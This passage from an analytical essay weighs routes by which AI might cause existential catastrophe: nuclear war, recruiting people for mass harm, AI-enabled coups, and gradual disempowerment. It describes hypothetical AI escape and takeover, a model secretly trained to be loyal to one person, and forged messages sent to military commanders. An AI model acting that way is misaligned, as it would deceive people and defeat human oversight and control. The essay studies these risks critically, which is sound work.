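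The step from war to existential catastrophe is the weakest in this route, because every earlier step has at least a partial precedent. Vermeer's team expected people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Climate modelling published in 2022 by Xia and colleagues suggested that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine. That would be the worst event in human history, but billions of people would still be alive, and nobody knows whether they would rebuild. RAND's study, as quoted by The Sociable, notes that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so a nuclear war would at least be a very large existential risk factor.

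### People recruited for mass harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have long warned about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI would not need robots at first, because it could get people to act for it. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, acquires money, gets people to work for it, and arranges the release of an engineered disease. Society then gives Sable more computers and robots to help treat the sick and replace lost workers, until Sable no longer needs people.

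Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to predict these details. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against the best computer program, who cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison assumes that both sides start with equal forces, as chess players do. But an AI that has to hire people to do its physical work starts with very little, and even a grandmaster can lose to a decent amateur after giving up his queen and both rooks. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could make up for almost any initial disadvantage. But an AI that strong could probably find ways to win that barely involved people, so their argument gives more reason to worry about superintelligence in general than about social manipulation.

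To do mass harm through recruits, an AI would have to find suitable people, get them to act, keep the plan secret from anyone who would stop it, and turn their work into violence on an enormous scale. It could recruit people by convincing them, paying them, or hiding the purpose of the work.

The best-known estimate of how much mass media can add to mass killing comes from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. A radio station called RTLM had encouraged its listeners to take part. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, largely by accident, so the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) could estimate the broadcasts' effect by comparing violence in otherwise similar villages. He measured participation by how many people the local courts later prosecuted. He estimated that the station was responsible for about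 a tenth of the participation, or roughly 51,000 people, and for nearly a third of the violence by militias and other organised groups.

His critics doubt that the station had such a large effect. The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that the violence did not closely follow the broadcasts in time or place, and that perpetrators he interviewed mostly described being recruited face to face. Gordon Danning (2018) questioned whether the station's effect on people's behavior could be inferred from where they could receive it. A village with good reception may have had few radios, and its residents may have listened without being influenced.

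Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about 90% of participation in the genocide had other causes. Officials, soldiers and militias were already organising the killing, and the station helped them. An AI could do more than a radio station because it can respond to each person individually, but it would still need people to hand out weapons and punish those who refused to take part. Rwanda is therefore better evidence that propaganda can worsen existing violence than that it can start a genocide.

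Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is a test case for what a small number of devoted people can do. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war, and the group wanted weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks injured thousands more.

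Aum had already solved the first problems an AI recruiter would face. Its members obeyed orders to kill, and the group avoided a major police raid until two days after the subway attack, even though members had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989. It still caused far less destruction than it wanted because, despite its money and devoted members, its weapons did not work well. Producing effective weapons is the step where an AI that relies on recruits is most likely to fail. An AI could supply some of the expertise and planning that Aum lacked, though written advice would not give recruits hands-on skill. Aum's failure is therefore less reassuring than it was in 1995, and it cannot show that every other group would fail.

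Recruits who did not know the purpose of their work would be easier to find than fanatics. Workers at a chemical plant could think they were supplying an ordinary customer, much as the movers in the piano example thought they were doing an ordinary job. RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario would require this kind of deception on an industrial scale for years, and anyone who measured the atmosphere might discover it.

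To cause extinction, the AI would also have to reach the survivors. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a 2025 reply by the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory to the RAND study, objects that RAND assumed an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, when it could hire people instead. The objection is fair for the early steps but weaker for the last ones, when money would have lost its value and the remaining communities would be refusing to let strangers in.

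### A seizure of power

The Observatory's more important objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could decide later what to do with it. If the loss of control was permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI killed nobody else.

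The example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country. An AI would need something that could do the same job. The example also leaves out that other countries' armies drove the Germans out five years later. A worldwide seizure of power would leave nobody outside to do that, which makes it so dangerous but also much harder to carry out.

People could also seize power with the help of AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that would-be dictators have always needed many other people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. In December 2024, for example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament, but many of them held back, and within about three hours lawmakers had met and voted to end martial law. Machines built to obey the president might have kept the lawmakers out.

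An AI-enabled coup would begin with armed forces and government offices replacing people with AI systems. Those systems would have to obey a small group, which would then act before its opponents could organise. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could insist that military AI obey even his illegal orders. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to themselves, and that loyalty could survive when other institutions adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade while everyone else had weaker ones.

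A group without an army of machines would have to win over officers and officials. The persuasion experiments give little reason to think an AI could talk a loyal colonel into treason, since nobody in them risked prison. But a plotter may not need to change the colonel's convictions. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mainly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing everyone that the coup has already succeeded. That is why plotters used to try to seize radio stations. An AI could send each commander forged messages, perhaps in familiar voices, saying that the others had joined. The deception would only have to last until enough commanders acted on it. But a few telephone calls could ruin it, because the commanders know each other and have good reason to check.

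The weakest step is from control of one country to permanent control of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that tries to explain how this could happen. On this view, AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into one that rivals can't overcome, and its owner could develop weapons that disable every rival's defences at little cost. The conclusion depends on the leader advancing so fast that rivals cannot copy its methods, steal its models or attack before it is ready. Amadori and colleagues also point out that the winning state might not remain stable. A coup in a country with nuclear weapons and the best AI would still be extremely serious, even if the new rulers never controlled anywhere else.

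### Whether intelligence is power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumption behind many of these stories that a more capable AI is necessarily more powerful. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that the word "intelligence" mixes up capability (what a system can do) with power (how far it can change the world). For example, a bank can buy a more capable program without letting it approve payments. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect control over advanced AI to remain "primarily in the hands of people and organizations".

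Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. Rewriting its code, for example, would not give it a bank's permission. They also think that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. They still expect AI to do some harm and to have large effects, and they compare it to electricity.

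Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the AI forecast *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have brought human abilities to the highest level possible, so AI could exceed them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misunderstood what they meant by human ability. In their view, people become more capable through training and tools, including AI, so an AI should be compared with a well-equipped team.

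The contest with elite debaters came close to that comparison, because the debaters had practised for hours with an AI coaching tool. The AI still won, but it did so by changing opinions on policy. In the donation experiment, people did give up some of a £1 bonus, but few would say that giving pennies to Save the Children is against one's interests. The prediction has therefore not been refuted, partly because nobody has tested it properly. Some of the routes also don't require people to act against their interests. For example, a commander who joins a coup because he thinks it has succeeded is acting in what he takes to be his own interest.

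Other replies concern scale and speed. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly praises Narayanan and Kapoor but says they only touch on the danger of doing things faster and on a larger scale than ever before. For example, an employer who discriminates used to need somebody to reject each applicant. Automation removes those people and their chance to object, as it would have removed the reluctant soldiers in Seoul. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

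Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability does not automatically bring power. Their argument counts most against the recruitment route, in which an AI has to build up power from nothing. It counts less against the nuclear route, because the warheads already exist and a deceiver only needs to mislead the people who command them. In a coup, people deliberately give AI systems power, and a very small group of people can keep control throughout.

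They also argued in their guide that controlling AI did not seem particularly hard. The breaches of July 2026 are evidence against this, although better precautions would probably have prevented them. Institutions have many chances to stop a dangerous system, as the two say, but they don't always take them.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Each of these routes needs many things to go wrong, so an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps depends heavily on the values chosen. Assigning an invented probability of 0.5 ("as likely as not") to each of the five premises gives a product of about 3%, while assigning 0.9 ("very likely") gives about 59%, nearly 19 times as high.

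The statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president shows how this method can go wrong. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the stages were also connected, because whatever got Trump through the early ones was likely to help him in the later ones.

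The five premises are also connected. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will become extremely capable. If it does, each premise has a probability of 0.9, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.1. Each premise then has an average probability of 0.5, and multiplying the five as if they were independent again gives 3%. But the correct probability that all five are true is half of 59% plus half of almost nothing, or about 30%. If the premise about reach turns out to be true, AI has probably become extremely capable, so the probability of the premise about influence rises from 50% to 82%. In principle, each estimate should already allow for this, but people find it hard to keep adjusting their estimates.

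Connections can also lower the result. If an AI's influence were strong enough to cause obvious damage, governments might act sooner and be more likely to stop it.

The choice of steps also affects the estimate. A sceptic can split each of the five premises into two, give all ten parts a probability of 0.9, and lower the overall probability from 59% to 35% without learning anything new about AI. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A believer can raise the estimate by merging several doubtful steps into one that sounds plausible.

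Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route also leaves out the other routes. If three independent routes each had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9%. But one route can make another more or less likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with a great deal of power, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over for itself. A nuclear war, on the other hand, might destroy the data centres that a later AI takeover would need.

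In the example with an even chance of extremely capable AI, three routes that succeeded or failed separately would give a total of about 47%, even though every premise in every route has an average probability of 0.5. Someone who judges each premise to be as likely as not is therefore not committed to 3%, because the same judgments are also compatible with 47%.

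## How social damage could become a slow and permanent loss

Unlike a nuclear war or a coup, distrust and dependence build up over years, often without any single event that makes the news. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that such slow damage could also end in an existential catastrophe.

### One overwhelming event or many small harms

Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause the catastrophe. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do it. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until it collapsed irreversibly after an event that a healthier society might have survived.

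Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission of greenhouse gas does much damage. The harms from AI could also reinforce each other. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, which it then treats as a reason for more surveillance. Damage from many such loops can build up with little visible effect and then, past some threshold, cause a sudden change. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for a whole society, and she doesn't try to estimate it.

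Her main scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack people's networked mirrors and refrigerators, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

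In one scenario, financial markets are already unstable and years of propaganda have divided people when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets collapse, and people riot, too divided to cooperate with attempts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments struggling at home can't organise a common response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

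The scenario explains well how distrust could make a disaster worse. But the wars and the simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be terrible even for a society whose citizens trusted each other, so the slow damage explains less of the outcome than it first appears to. Kasirzadeh also says the collapse could be irreversible, but doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

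### Three related accounts

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could make other catastrophes more likely even if it became no more capable than the systems people were building in 2022. Recommendation software that promotes angry posts could divide the public and then parliaments, which would make it harder to pass laws against any danger. Rivalry over AI could also push nuclear states towards conflict, large companies could become too powerful for governments to regulate, and surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power. In their diagram of these effects, tension between states adds to five of the six sources of existential risk. They warn against reading much into such counts, because the diagram shows which things are connected but not how strongly.

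A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together they will be much worse than the sum of each alone, and that the total could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. As an invented example, a cyberattack that closes a hospital might kill ten people, and a false rumour about a medicine might kill another ten. If the rumour spreads while the hospital can't answer questions, the two together might kill fifty.

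Disinformation, inequality and easier access to weapons could interact in many ways. Bales thinks the most general is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Attacks by small groups with AI-designed weapons could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private clinics and gated communities have less reason to fix problems they barely notice. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problems are.

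Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. He sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers, and he mentions only in a footnote that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation and so reduce other harms. His model is a good reason to study these harms together, but it does not show how likely the catastrophe is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that would not require society to break down. People keep institutions useful to humans partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper suggests that institutions' need for people may matter even more. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things people want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of economic output for over a century. Governments need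 taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and avoid enraging them. Even an ideology needs living believers, which limits how much it can harm them before it dies out.

If AI came to do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, these protections would disappear. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens, even if it still held elections. Harmful ideas could spread from one AI system to another even if no person believed them. People could lose control this way without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. In the milder version, they would be comfortable and perhaps rich but no longer decide anything important. In the more extreme version, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to get enough to eat.

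An obvious remedy is to give people a share of the wealth AI produces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps this route as a flowchart from lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and it also places much of the prevention at this late stage. Kulveit and colleagues object that such payments would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. This is a serious objection, although pensioners already live partly on public money and remain a powerful group of voters. It is much stronger if governments no longer need anyone's consent.

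| Account | What AI damages | How the catastrophe happens | Whether it needs a final shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | The ability of economic, political and military systems to absorb shocks | A triggering event causes a collapse | Yes |
| Existential risk factor (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen) | Public information and relations of power | Mostly through another danger, such as nuclear war or a pandemic | Usually |
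| Polycrisis (Bales) | The capacity to respond, through harms that worsen each other | A few people gain extreme power, competing AI systems end up running society, or an AI takes over | No |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions' need for people | People lose all influence over institutions that may otherwise work well | No |

### From false claims to a failed response

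Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect the loss of trust to pandemics, and there is already evidence from COVID-19 on part of that connection. Suppose a new and deadly disease reaches a country where AI has exposed people to many conflicting medical claims. For this to end in an existential catastrophe, five things would have to happen in turn.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| AI spreads false or conflicting claims about the disease | Partial: chatbots have repeated an invented illness as real, but fake accounts reach few people |
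| Many people stop trusting health authorities | Weak: no good measurement of AI's own effect |
| Those people refuse vaccines or ignore advice | Good: experiments on intentions, and experience with COVID-19 |
| More people catch the disease and die | Fairly good: comparisons between countries |
| Humanity permanently loses its prospects | None |

The evidence is best for the middle step of the chain, where false claims change what people intend to do. Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to adults in Britain and the United States. The share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points compared with a control group. The researchers measured only intentions, and only right after people read the claims.

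A small change in behaviour can make a large difference near a threshold. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine fully protects nine out of ten people who take it. If 80% of people take it, 72% are immune, each case leads to 0.84 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. If 70% take it, 63% are immune, each case leads to 1.11 new ones, and the outbreak grows.

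The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries and territories and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other more. High-trust countries also differ from others in many other ways, so trust may not explain the whole difference in infections.

It is much less clear that AI would cause the loss of trust. Conspiracy theories about COVID-19 spread widely before ChatGPT existed. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied Facebook stories that cast doubt on vaccines. They estimated that stories fact-checkers had not flagged as false reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did, mainly because far more people saw them. Some of the most widely read unflagged stories came from established newspapers. As in elections, an AI would need to find readers for its falsehoods, though a popular chatbot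 already has a large audience.

The last step has no support. Despite the conspiracy theories, about 70% of the world's population eventually took at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A deadlier disease might persuade more people to take precautions, because even someone who distrusts the government can see neighbours dying. A society could still respond so slowly that millions died unnecessarily, but most people would survive and could learn from the failure.

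If the danger were an AI copying itself between data centres, there would be less evidence at almost every step. Public trust would also matter less at first. AISI, for example, ended its July test runs without having to persuade anyone outside the institute. Trust would matter more for the slower work of passing laws that restrict dangerous AI before an emergency, since politicians who can't agree whether earlier incidents were serious will probably not agree on a law. There is no documented case of public confusion stopping anyone from shutting down a dangerous AI.

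### Why recovery might fail this time

Societies have recovered from severe damage. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population eventually grew back. Germans lived under Nazi propaganda for twelve years, yet West Germany was a stable democracy within a generation. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the few scribes who could write disappeared with them, and most Greeks went without writing for about four centuries until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

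Outsiders helped in the last two cases. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, and the Phoenicians already had an alphabet to borrow. Kasirzadeh answers the historical objection by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. A collapse that reached everywhere would leave no outsiders to help. This explains how the damage would spread, but it doesn't explain why the damage would be permanent, since the survivors would still have libraries, tools and the knowledge that a better society had once existed.

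Social damage can be permanent only if the yearly chance of recovery falls almost to zero and stays there. Suppose people living under a terrible regime have just a 1% chance of escaping it each year. The chance that they would still be trapped after 500 years is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. For the loss to be permanent, something has to keep blocking recovery long after the original damage.

The most direct candidate for a slow and permanent loss is a regime that uses AI to stay in power. Its AI-run forces might not hold back as the soldiers in Seoul did, and AI surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. The shah of Iran had oil money but still needed soldiers, and he fell in 1979. A regime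 with an AI-run army would not depend on soldiers.

Even then, the regime could fall in other ways. Its leaders might fight over who controls the machines, or a successor might want to relax the rules. Its founder could try to prevent both by having an AI enforce his wishes after his death. The regime would then last only as long as nobody changed the AI and the AI never developed a serious fault, which seems hard to guarantee for centuries.

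Very rapid change could let a regime establish itself before opponents understood what was happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would still think and hold elections at their current speed. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Societies usually take years to learn from mistakes, and by then a new regime might be too strong to remove. This argument depends on a forecast that could be wrong, and AI advisers might help people decide faster. It also gives more reason to think a bad regime could take hold than to think it would last forever.

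A society could also become unable to manage without AI's judgement. Bales expects groups that hand decisions over to AI to outcompete those that don't, so any company or country that reversed this would fall behind. He also worries that AI systems would pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of what people actually value. People would also lose the skills needed to take back control. The Greeks lost writing partly because so few had practised it.

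People can depend on something and still keep control. Most people can't grow their own food or judge a surgeon's technique, but they can change supermarkets and get a second opinion. Depending on AI would be far more dangerous if every available system gave the same bad advice and nobody could check it. A country could preserve some independent judgement by having people regularly work without AI, just as airline pilots still practise flying by hand. Competition gives companies a reason to skip this expense, but laws can bind all the competitors, as laws against child labour do. Rival countries find it much harder to agree on such laws, so the argument about competition is strongest for them.

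People might also fail to notice what they were losing. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, the economy grows quickly and public services work better than ever, so the usual statistics would not show the loss. If people also learned about the world mainly through AI, they might never hear that anything was wrong. Harari similarly feared that a society could lose the conversation it needs to correct itself, but he expected that conversation to break down, whereas here it might remain pleasant.

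People would probably notice the loss, however. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure it, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular culture people still create. If workers' share of the American economy fell steeply after a century near 60%, economists and workers would see it. Kulveit and colleagues rely more on the claim that noticing would not be enough, because companies could use their profits from AI to influence governments and public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did for decades. Yet smoking eventually declined in many countries despite that influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could replace the voters and officials who turned against it, which the tobacco companies could not do.

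In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include the feedback that makes harm worse but leave out the feedback that would limit it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ, which would give some a chance to learn from others' mistakes.

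But the machine-breakers lost, and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted police to suppress protest. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that humanity's past success in correcting itself doesn't guarantee success against an AI with superior abilities. He gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power without resisting, but fewer reasons to think their resistance would succeed.

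Of these candidates, a worldwide regime with AI soldiers and police comes closest to explaining why society would not recover. However, such a regime would depend mainly on force and on replacing people, and much less on persuading them. Propaganda and distrust might help it take power, but an AI that no longer needed people would have little reason to influence them. The best argument that the damage would be permanent therefore gives only limited support to the claim that an AI would do its harm mainly by influencing people.

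### Whether "existential" is the right word

Some of the disagreement is about what to call these outcomes. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in total. On that reading, an accumulation of small harms could never qualify. This seems too strict, because a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow is equally permanent whether it took fifty years to establish or began with a coup.

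A better criticism, which Kasirzadeh considers, is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, so a social breakdown is not what people usually mean by an existential catastrophe. Her scenario meets that definition only if the collapse is irreversible, and she shows at most that it might be.

Bales would stretch the word differently, to include a future in which most people live reasonably well but AI prevents them from ever reaching a much better one. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's life becomes worse than it is today. This fits the definition, but it puts a future whose people may be healthier and richer than we are in the same category as extinction. To judge how much those people had lost, we would have to compare their lives with a future that nobody has seen.

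This dispute matters partly because criteria like OpenAI's could leave out slow damage. Calling the damage existential would be a reason to include it, but nobody has shown that it is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly avoid the problem by describing AI as a risk factor, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her own idea, which she calls accumulative catastrophic risk. She wants the bodies that oversee different parts of society to share data on how harms from AI combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Such monitoring would be useful whether the risk is called existential or catastrophic, since a society could probably still recover from most of the harms it found.
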